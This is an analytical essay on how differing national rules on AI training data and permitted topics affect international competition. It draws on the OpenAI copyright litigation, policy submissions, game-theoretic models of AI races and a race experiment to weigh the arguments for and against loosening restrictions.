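# Competition between countries whose AI developers face different rules on training data and permitted topics

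## The rules that differ and the terms needed to compare them

Companies that develop AI models compete worldwide but work under different national laws. Among other things, these laws differ on what material a developer may use to train a model and what the finished model may discuss. Such a difference between competitors' rules is a regulatory asymmetry. Some officials and companies argue that the asymmetry penalises the country with the stricter rules, which should therefore relax them. Their opponents answer that the rules protect people who need protection regardless of what happens abroad, or that any penalty is small.

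A lawsuit in New York raises most of the issues in dispute. In September 2023 the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its use of books to train models without permission. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar suits, including one by the New York Times, are now before a single federal judge. The authors' case concerns 212 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it trained two older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly on books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes books without their publishers' permission, but maintains that the training was lawful.

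On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a copyright case, telling the court that rules that hold back the American AI industry "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). OpenAI had told the government in 2025 that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data" (Tech Edition, 2025). The department addressed the newspaper's claims but said its reasoning also covered the authors' claims. It took a position only on training, leaving open how a company may acquire its copies and what happens when a model reproduces protected text, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). The filing is only advisory. Both sides finished their written arguments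 in November 2026, and the court has not yet scheduled a hearing, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

The government's filing makes one claim about American copyright law and another about foreign rivals. The claim about rivals isn't specific to books, so someone could just as easily make it against a privacy law or a rule that stops chatbots from giving instructions for making nerve agents. Its strength in each case depends on how the rule affects the model and who would be harmed without it.

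### How developers make a language model, and where the rules act

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To build one, a developer first collects text, much of it copied from the web with the methods search engines use. OpenAI puts the amount at hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. The developer then removes duplicates, converts the words into numbers and cuts the text into excerpts.

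Developers can also leave material out at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, notes that careful selection of data can reduce copyright and privacy violations and remove examples of dangerous knowledge. Rules on copyright and personal data act mainly at this stage because they regulate the copying or collecting itself. Rosati (2025) points out in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* that the US Copyright Office considers both assembling a dataset of protected works and training on it to involve the owner's right of reproduction.

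Pretraining comes next. The model receives an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and gives each possible next word a probability. In OpenAI's illustration, "chicken" gets 35% and "beef" 20%. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (as many as trillions of them) that determine its predictions. The cycle repeats millions of times on different excerpts. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

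After training, a developer can't simply delete a novel from a model, because the novel isn't stored as a file, but the model may still reproduce parts of it. The authors' expert sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them passages from the disputed books with an instruction to continue. The longest passage the models reproduced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. Such copying is very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's own expert searched outputs from 20 million conversations and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Researchers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" material, but their methods can fail when someone tries to extract the material, and can damage the model's other abilities. A developer that discovers too late that it should have excluded something may therefore have to either pay for it or train the model again.

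In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and human ratings of its answers, teaching it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Most rules about what a model may say take effect at this stage. The same method works for any subject. OpenAI uses it to make its models refuse requests for copyrighted text, and another developer could use it to make a model refuse questions about a banned political party.

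Finally, the developer can add filters around the finished model to check what users type and what the model writes back. OpenAI has a filter that compares outputs with an index of passages its models seemed prone to repeat.

The stage at which a rule applies matters for competition because it affects how far the rule reaches. A company can run a strict filter in one country and a loose one in another, but it is much less likely to pretrain a separate model for each country when a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A data rule in one large market can therefore shape the product sold in all of them. The EU relies on a similar effect. Constantin notes that its AI Act applies copyright obligations to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained.

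Filters only work while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (also called weights), run it without the developer's filters, and weaken its refusals with further training. Adding material that was left out of the training data is harder, although selecting data on the scale used for training introduces errors of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

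### Four kinds of restriction

Suppose country A keeps a rule, country B drops it, and developers in B then do what A forbids. If the people they hurt live in B, this is "harm at home", and A's rule still fully protects A's people, whatever it costs A's companies. If the damage also reaches A, it is "shared harm", and A bears the full burden of its rule but gets only part of the protection.

Copyright protects authors, publishers and others who own creative work. American courts have not settled whether training AI on protected works is fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists two California rulings from June 2025 that favoured AI developers on different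 grounds, and a September 2026 appeals ruling against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The appeals court distinguished that tool from models that generate text.

Other countries have a statutory text and data mining exception, which allows people to copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's consent. The EU has one for scientific research and a broader one for anyone, including companies. The broader one does not apply to content covered by an opt-out, a rights holder's notice that the content is off limits. Owners often put this notice in robots.txt, a file on a website that lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. Rosati cautions against treating such exceptions as a general licence to train, since text and data mining is only part of training. She concludes that no existing exception or fair-use-style defence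 fully covers unlicensed training.

Copyright infringement mostly causes lost income, and a court can identify and compensate the owners who lose it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled claims over books it had downloaded from pirate websites for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. Copyright belongs only roughly on the "at home" side of the line, because web crawls take in books from everywhere, and a Chinese developer that copies American novels injures American novelists.

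**Personal data.** Data protection laws, the best known of which is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, protect the people whom the data describe. A crawl of the public web picks up home addresses, old arrest reports and forum posts in which people discuss their illnesses. The law can restrict the collection of this data and let people demand that it be corrected or erased, which is difficult once pretraining is over. Personal data also crosses borders, but the harm is mostly domestic. A patient in Lyon benefits when a French developer leaves their records out of its training set, whatever a developer in Shenzhen does with Chinese records.

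**Political censorship** is state-required refusal, omission or distortion in a model's answers on political subjects. China, for instance, requires public chatbots to respect "core socialist values". Such rules most directly protect the government itself, though it will usually say they protect public order. They harm users, who get a false answer or none. This harm comes from compliance, since a chatbot that breaks the rules by answering truthfully injures hardly anyone. It occurs mostly in the censoring country, although an open-weight model can carry its trained-in evasions to users abroad. Censorship also complicates any simple ranking of countries from strict to free, because a state may be lax about copyright but severe about history.

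Limits on **dangerous topics** cover knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A developer can apply them early, through hazardous-knowledge filtering (removing the material from the training data), or later, through refusals and output filters. They protect everybody, including people in countries with no such rule. An engineered pathogen released in one country will not stay there, and an attacker can download an open-weight model from anywhere. Of the four kinds of restriction, this one most clearly concerns a shared harm, so it is where a country acting alone can protect its people least.

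### Law and company policy

Much of what a chatbot refuses to discuss is not prohibited by law. Developers set many of the limits on dangerous topics themselves, in published safety frameworks that say what they will do if a model has a hazardous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates a dozen of these frameworks. Some are worded more strictly than any statute. In the version tabulated there, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model at the highest level of risk until safeguards are in place. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and the same report cites research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Laws have begun to address some of the same issues, among them the EU's AI Act and a California statute on transparency about safety frameworks.

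Users can easily miss the distinction between law and company policy, because a refusal looks the same whether a ministry or a company ordered it. The distinction matters a good deal to the argument about competition, because a government can help its developers catch up by repealing a law but cannot repeal a policy they chose themselves. If a company drops its own policy because a foreign competitor has none, it is responding to competitive pressure, but no state has loosened its rules. The same measure can also be law in one place and policy in another. An opt-out in robots.txt has legal consequences under the EU's exception, but in a country whose law gives it no force, each developer decides whether to honour it.

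Some rules are also too unsettled to compare precisely. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the White House believes training on copyrighted material is lawful but wants the courts to decide, and has asked Congress not to interfere. Until the courts decide, nobody can say exactly how strict the American rule is.

### Three positions and four questions

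A country that keeps a limit on its own developers when rivals keep none is practising unilateral restraint. People disagree about whether it should, and their answers come down to three:

- **Match the rival.** A country should lift limits that rival developers do not face, because otherwise it gives up its lead and the rival's models spread anyway.
- **Keep the restraint.** A country should keep limits that protect rights or safety whatever its rivals do, because its own people still benefit and the cost in competitiveness may be small.
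- **Restrain by agreement.** A country should keep a limit for as long as its rivals keep a comparable one, and should negotiate to bring that about.

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a novelist's consent should count against national advantage. The rest depends on four questions of fact. Are rival developers less restricted once censorship and actual enforcement are counted? How much worse does a model become when its developer leaves out forbidden data? How much worse does it become when its developer limits the topics it may discuss? Have governments loosened their rules for fear of falling behind, or have they mostly talked about it?

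## How unequal rules create pressure to loosen them

Looser rules abroad create pressure to loosen rules at home only if domestic developers lose something under the stricter rules, or fear that they will. Those developers may then ask their government for relief. If it loosens its rules, the rival government's developers face freer competitors, and that government may loosen its own rules in response. If the two governments keep responding to each other in this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which both end up with weaker rules than either would prefer.

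*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that a version of this is already under way and calls it "Regulation Sacrifice." Governments profess support for responsible AI, but because they see AI as an arms race, they cut rules at home and commit to little abroad.

### Where the chain can break

Developers from countries with different rules sometimes face the same rules when they compete in one market. For example, French and Chinese developers have the same copyright duties, on paper, in the European market. In other cases, the stricter rule costs developers almost nothing. They may still complain, because they have as much reason to lobby over a cost they fear as over an actual one, and officials largely depend on them for estimates of the cost.

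American developers who lobby for looser rules also face opposition from novelists, newspapers and publishers, who have lobbyists and lawyers of their own. And a government can help its developers without changing the rule, for instance by subsidising their chips or paying for licences.

When one state loosens its rules, a race follows only if its competitors loosen theirs in response. A state that censors chatbots to protect itself has no obvious reason to censor less because a competitor has relaxed its copyright law, and a state that never had a given rule cannot loosen it. In either case, the state that relaxed its rules has given up some protection without starting a race.

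Research on older industries suggests that regulatory races are rare. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys work on labour standards, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. It argues that a race occurs only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. It finds that these two conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, domestic politics left different places with different rules. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race.

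This is a reason for doubt about AI too, though not a decisive one. Firms in those industries threatened to leave, whereas AI developers mostly warn that they will lose to a foreign rival, which they can do without moving. A government that believes world power is at stake may also react more strongly than one that stands to lose a factory.

### A worked example

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100 (all numbers here are invented), and each has an even chance of winning it. Each has a rule that protects its citizens from its developers. If only one state loosens its rule, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but its citizens suffer harm that its government counts as a loss of 10. If both loosen their rules, the odds return to even and the citizens of both states suffer the harm.

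A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus any harm at home. If only one state loosens its rules, its expected payoff is 70 − 10 = 60.

| | B keeps its rule | B loosens its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rule** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| **A loosens its rule** | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

A does better by loosening its rule whether it expects B to keep its own (60 instead of 50) or loosen it (40 instead of 30). B reasons the same way, so both loosen and get 40, although both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, has the same structure. The paper rejects that case, partly on the grounds that racing would make opponents more likely to race.

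The dilemma arises only when the gain in a state's chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the harm from loosening. Here the gain is 20 percentage points, which is worth 20, against a harm of 10, so the break-even gain is 10 points. Suppose instead that the rule hardly hampers developers, and loosening it alone adds only 5 points. A state that loosens alone then gets 55 − 10 = 45, down from 50. If its rival has already loosened, it gets 45 by keeping its rule and 40 by following. The state is therefore better off keeping its rule whatever its rival does.

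A state may have no reason to copy even a rival that places no restrictions on its AI developers. That depends on how much the state's own rule hinders its developers, which has to be measured.

The other two quantities, the prize and the harm, are harder to measure, and people who disagree about loosening may be disagreeing about them. If the prize were worth 300, an edge of 5 points would be worth 15, and loosening would again be worthwhile. Someone who expects AI to determine which country dominates the century will assign the prize a very large value and so want to remove even small handicaps. The harm includes only what the government counts, so a government that cares little about novelists' income will count their losses as close to zero, however large they are.

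### Repeating the game

States can usually revise their rules more than once, so we can model the two states as playing the same game repeatedly. In the harshest form of conditional restraint, each state announces that it will keep its rule as long as the other does, and that it will loosen its rule permanently after a single breach.

The threat works only if each state cares enough about later rounds. Suppose a state gives the next round a weight of 0.5, so that a payoff counts for half as much with each round it is delayed. Permanent restraint is then worth 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which adds up to 100. A state that breaks the rule gets 60 now and 40 in every later round, which is worth 60 + 20 + 10 and so on, also adding up to 100. At any weight of 0.5 or more, a state therefore gains nothing from a breach. This makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a state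 that expects the other to loosen still does best by loosening too.

A government gives the next round less weight when it is impatient or thinks the contest will soon be over. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the current round will settle everything, that weight can't be above 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 needed for the threat to work. Secrecy also makes cheating harder to deter. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheating government gets the payoff of 60 twice, and the weight needed to deter it rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A rival may take some time to notice a quiet decision to stop enforcing a statute, whereas a change to the statute itself is public.

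So far both states have suffered from their own loosening. Suppose B doesn't, either because the people the rule protects live elsewhere or because its government doesn't care about them. B now gets 50 if both restrain, 70 if it loosens alone, and 50 if both loosen. A's threat to loosen permanently no longer deters B, because B gets 50 a round whether both loosen or both restrain. B can take 70 for one round and lose nothing afterwards. B would keep restraining only if it gave the next round a weight of 1, which means caring about the distant future as much as the present, and no impatient government does that.

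If loosening by either state also creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 5, B gets only 65 by loosening alone and 40 if both loosen, since it then bears the danger from both. B still suffers no harm at home, but its threshold falls from 1 to 0.6.

One formula gives all these thresholds. G is the amount a state adds to its expected winnings by loosening its rules when the other state does not (20 here), H is the harm this does at home, and D is the danger that each state's loosening imposes on both. The threat deters a state that gives the next round a weight of at least (G − H − D) / (G + D).

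| Harm at home (H) | Shared danger (D) | Lowest weight at which the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |

Governments can bargain more easily over shared dangers than over rights that only one of them values. If both fear an engineered pathogen, each has its own reason to want the other's developers to leave weapons biology out of their models, and a breakdown of restraint would hurt both. But if only one government cares whether novelists consent to the use of their work in training, it can't pressure the other by threatening to drop its own protections. It would have to offer something else, such as access to a market, or keep its rule alone and accept any disadvantage that follows.

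A shared danger affects B's decision only if B's government believes in it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include accumulating shared risks, such as misuse, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### What formal race models add

Most formal models of AI races deal with precautions against disaster, and few cover copyright or censorship. They are still useful here because they show which features of a race make cutting corners attractive.

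*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

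In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With a maximum capability of 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

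The maximum capability works here much like the size of the edge in the worked example. When it is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The teams take no precautions at all when it is close to zero, because skimping is then nearly the only way to win.

Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the risk. With two fully hostile teams and the same maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if every team knows every team's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot.

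*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers over many rounds. A developer that acts safely advances at normal speed and takes precautions that lower its payoff. An unsafe developer avoids that loss and advances faster, by a factor s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In each round, it may also be caught and earn nothing. Developers copy successful strategies, and some start safe and then repeat the other side's last move.

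The results depend on how soon the race will end. Suppose the prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, and unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, because the risk outweighs the time saved. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only when the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, everyone develops unsafely and benefits from it, so a safety rule does harm. Above 78%, developers behave safely without being forced to. The range between the thresholds is a "dilemma zone", where developers would be better off safe but end up unsafe. Regulation helps only in this zone, which widens as the number of competitors grows.

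Han and colleagues find that safe strategies take over when the prize is far off, and that developers are then sometimes too cautious for their own collective good. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the harm developers do to others, such as novelists or patients. Their finding therefore can't show that loosening a rule that protects those people would be good for society.

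In the early-race formulas, even a 5% speed advantage is enough to trap developers, because the faster one takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. With the advantage set to 1.05 instead of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from about 5% to 68%. In the worked example, by contrast, a small edge shifted the odds only slightly, and the pressure to loosen vanished. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how much it slows developers down and, when the lag is small, on whether the contest is closer to a winner-take-all race or to an ordinary market in which the second-best product still sells.

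### Models with a shared danger

In several newer models, the disaster affects all competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at its own pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing, and if it is high, the only one is restraint. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

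Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can react. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a breach and respond to it, as the threat in the repeated game requires.

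Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies passing through a period in which AI speeds up its own development. If they race, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. When one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. This result is slightly more favorable to unilateral restraint than the usual warning that rivals will press ahead.

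*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The number of competitors matters, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

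*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less into reducing risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

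The countries in that model are identical, unlike real competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead and examines when each would pause work on AI far beyond human ability. There are four possible situations, depending mainly on the size of the lead and how bad the states think a loss of control would be. Both states may pause, both may race, or both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other enough to begin one. In the fourth situation, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

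### An experiment with a simple race

All of this is theory, which assumes that players do whatever the equations make worthwhile. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

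In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead when the game ended received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

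The winner, but not the loser, might also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would therefore face a 30% risk.

In two of the three groups, a pair of players could expect to do worse if both always chose Unsafe than if both always chose Safe. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

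Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10% after behaviour departed from their original model. Participants in that group chose Unsafe about 64% of the time, so the level of risk may have made a small difference.

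The results in the title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after seeing that their predictions had failed. In the clearest result, from the simpler versions of the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. With the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, the effect was in the same direction but just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

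The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fear of falling behind may well be real, but researchers would have to predict the effect in advance and find it in new data before anyone could rely on it much.

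### From players to states

The experiment differs from competition between states in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants had two minutes to decide and couldn't negotiate, whereas a state has months or years, diplomats, and many other dealings with its rival that it can use as rewards or threats. A state also has more than one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices, but in the United States judges decide the rule on training data, and they don't have to follow the president's view of the race. Slow institutions might break a cycle of retaliation that two participants would fall into within minutes, but they might also make a bad decision hard to reverse.

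A more basic problem is that the experiment and most of the models assume that unsafe development is faster, which is the point in dispute. An Unsafe player moves 50% faster because the designers chose that figure. This doesn't show that a developer who leaves out pirated books, or one whose chatbot avoids certain subjects, falls behind by 50%, or at all.

The harm also falls on different people in the experiment than in real competition. A player risks only their own winnings, and only if they win. In the researchers' analysis, a player facing a maximum risk of 90% can do well by deliberately staying half a step behind, because the loser is safe. Staying behind offers no such safety in a race where a disaster could strike everyone. With copyright, the developer that copies the books gains and their authors lose, while the government feels the loss only if the authors can make it a political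 problem. The fear for oneself that restrains players in these models would then have little effect on the government, which might loosen a copyright rule more readily than the models suggest.

The finding about the opponent's last move is the most likely to carry over to governments. It agrees with many earlier experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often copy the other side's last move. Governments watch each other's rules, and if they reciprocate similarly, a visible loosening by one state could lead others to loosen theirs even where the advantage is small. Visible restraint could have the opposite effect.

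Lagging behind seems a less reliable guide to where pressure to loosen rules will be strongest. In the "Subversion" case described by Roussel and colleagues, too, the trailing state takes the risks, which suggests that the pressure should be strongest in countries whose developers lag. But in the American copyright dispute, the US government appealed to foreign competition even though the country was generally thought to be in the lead, because it feared losing that lead.

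## The case for matching less restricted rivals

People who want looser rules at home usually start from a lead that they think their country could easily lose. At its strongest, their argument has five steps:

1. A model's abilities depend heavily on how much data its developer uses in training and how good that data is.
2. Developers in a rival country use data that the law at home forbids or may soon forbid.
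3. The home country's lead is so small that this difference could erase it.
4. Other countries will build on the leading country's models and absorb its values along with them.
5. A country that keeps its restriction alone therefore loses its lead, and with it much of its power to defend the values behind the restriction.

The conclusion is that the country should lift the restriction. The last step gives even the restriction's supporters a reason to agree. Someone who cares about authors' consent might still rather see a democracy with weak copyright lead than a state that ignores consent altogether.

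All five steps have to hold for the particular restriction in question. Even for copyright, people dispute whether Chinese developers are really freer.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

The best-known version of this argument comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, sent a 15-page proposal to the Trump administration, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan.

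Lehane wrote that China benefits from "copyright arbitrage", an advantage from differences between countries' copyright laws. He faulted the United States for not clearly protecting AI training by statute, and the EU for letting rights holders opt out, which shrinks the supply of data. He argued that Chinese developers probably have all the same data already and are unlikely to respect either system, so the rules handicap American developers and do little for authors.

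An American rule on training data can't keep authors' books out of every model, because a Chinese developer can copy them anyway, but it can help authors who want to be paid. A novelist who receives $3,000 from an American developer has that money even if no Chinese developer pays anything.

In his chapter on copyright, Lehane went further, writing that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He didn't estimate how much worse the American models would be. His evidence that the lead is narrow was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. He rated it no better than several American models. That evidence supports the third step of the argument, but he didn't show that looser data rules contributed to R1's quality.

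Lehane thinks fair use already covers training, so he did not ask for a new copyright exception. He asked the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, monitor how much data those firms can get, make more of its own data available, and give its views in lawsuits where necessary. The Justice Department did the last of these in September 2026. Matching a less restricted rival can therefore mean resisting a new restriction as well as repealing an old one.

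He made a similar complaint about "regulatory arbitrage". American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed giving companies relief from state laws if they voluntarily cooperate with the federal government.

But Lehane did not want to copy China on dangerous topics. He complained that DeepSeek's models more readily generate instructions for committing identity fraud.

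### Think tanks and the president

Much of the argument about values comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. Its paper *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition* (2025) argues that China will lead in AI if the United States doesn't. American developers don't have to obey speech codes, and the paper describes their freedom to train on the whole open internet as an advantage that copyright suits could destroy.

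*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) gives the fullest account of why data matters. It cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that the datasets behind leading language models double in size about every seven months, and that developers will have used all public human-written text by some point between 2026 and 2032. When data is scarce, a government that supplies it gives its developers an edge. Hwang and Levine describe Chinese plans for data exchanges, pooled public records and a trained workforce to label data. American agencies, by contrast, publish data in inconsistent formats and keep most of their data on paper in boxes.

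This part of their case requires no change to copyright, since the United States could digitise the boxes. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #11* that newly digitised government data gives American companies no advantage if Chinese companies can download it too.

Hwang and Levine also note that DeepSeek took books for one of its models from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. They think this technically broke Chinese rules, and conclude that Beijing cares more about models' output than about copyright. OpenAI also trained on books from a pirate library, so the example shows little difference between what the two countries' developers did, though there may be a larger difference in what happens to them afterwards.

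American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. For 500,000 works, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion. Hwang and Levine call the lawsuits an "existential threat" to American developers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered roughly 500,000 pirated books, and the company continues to develop leading models. But we can't infer from the settlement what a court would award for training on a large part of the web.

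Hwang and Levine think developers couldn't simply pay for all the works they use, because someone would have to measure what each work contributed, persuade very different owners to accept a single price, and set up a central licensing body. Mowshowitz favours mandatory licensing like that for music on the radio, under which owners have to accept payment and can't withhold the work. Hwang and Levine expect mandatory licensing to leave both developers and creators worse off. If it did work, however, developers would have the data and the dispute would be about its price, which is a much weaker reason to fear losing to China.

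In July 2025, as the White House released its AI plan, President Trump argued that AI companies can't pay for every work used in training. "You just can't do it," he said, then added, "China's not doing it." Publishers Weekly (2025) thought the remarks were unscripted. According to TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay*, he also said that AI companies can't copy or plagiarise an article, and compared training to a person learning from a book.

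If training is like reading, it should be legal whatever China or other rivals do, and there is no restriction to lift. Lehane, too, argued both that training is fair use and that the country can't risk a ruling that it isn't. The argument about rivals matters only if training isn't fair use or the courts might rule that it isn't.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another American think tank, directs the argument at allies. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (May 2026) argues that European rules take money and engineering time from American companies while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. Meta, for instance, spent 590,000 engineering hours, or a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. American companies have also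 paid 83% of all fines under the General Data Protection Regulation.

These figures show that the rules cost money, but not that they have made any American model worse. The Digital Markets Act doesn't regulate training data or what a chatbot may discuss, and a company can avoid a privacy fine by obeying the law.

One of ITIF's figures counts against the idea that the leading country's values are the ones that spread. Chinese language models went from 3% to 13% of the world market in the two months after R1's release, with the largest gains in developing countries. R1 was cheap and anyone could download it, but by Lehane's account it was no better than the best American models. Leading is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to spread its models.

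### Moving the training abroad

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on China. Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place. If the United States restricts training, a developer could train its model in a country that permits it and then sell the model to Americans. Authors would get nothing, and the United States would lose the jobs and the research. In *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, Levine (2025) names Japan and Singapore as possible destinations, and Hwang and Levine add Israel.

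Threats to move abroad produced the rare regulatory races in older industries. Such a threat is plausible in AI because a developer can rent computers abroad without moving its staff. But Hwang and Levine name no developer that has moved, and they report that 75% of the world's AI supercomputers are in the United States. Moving also wouldn't cancel a company's liability for what it had already copied. And a country can attach conditions to selling a model as well as to training it, as the EU does with the copyright duties in its AI Act.

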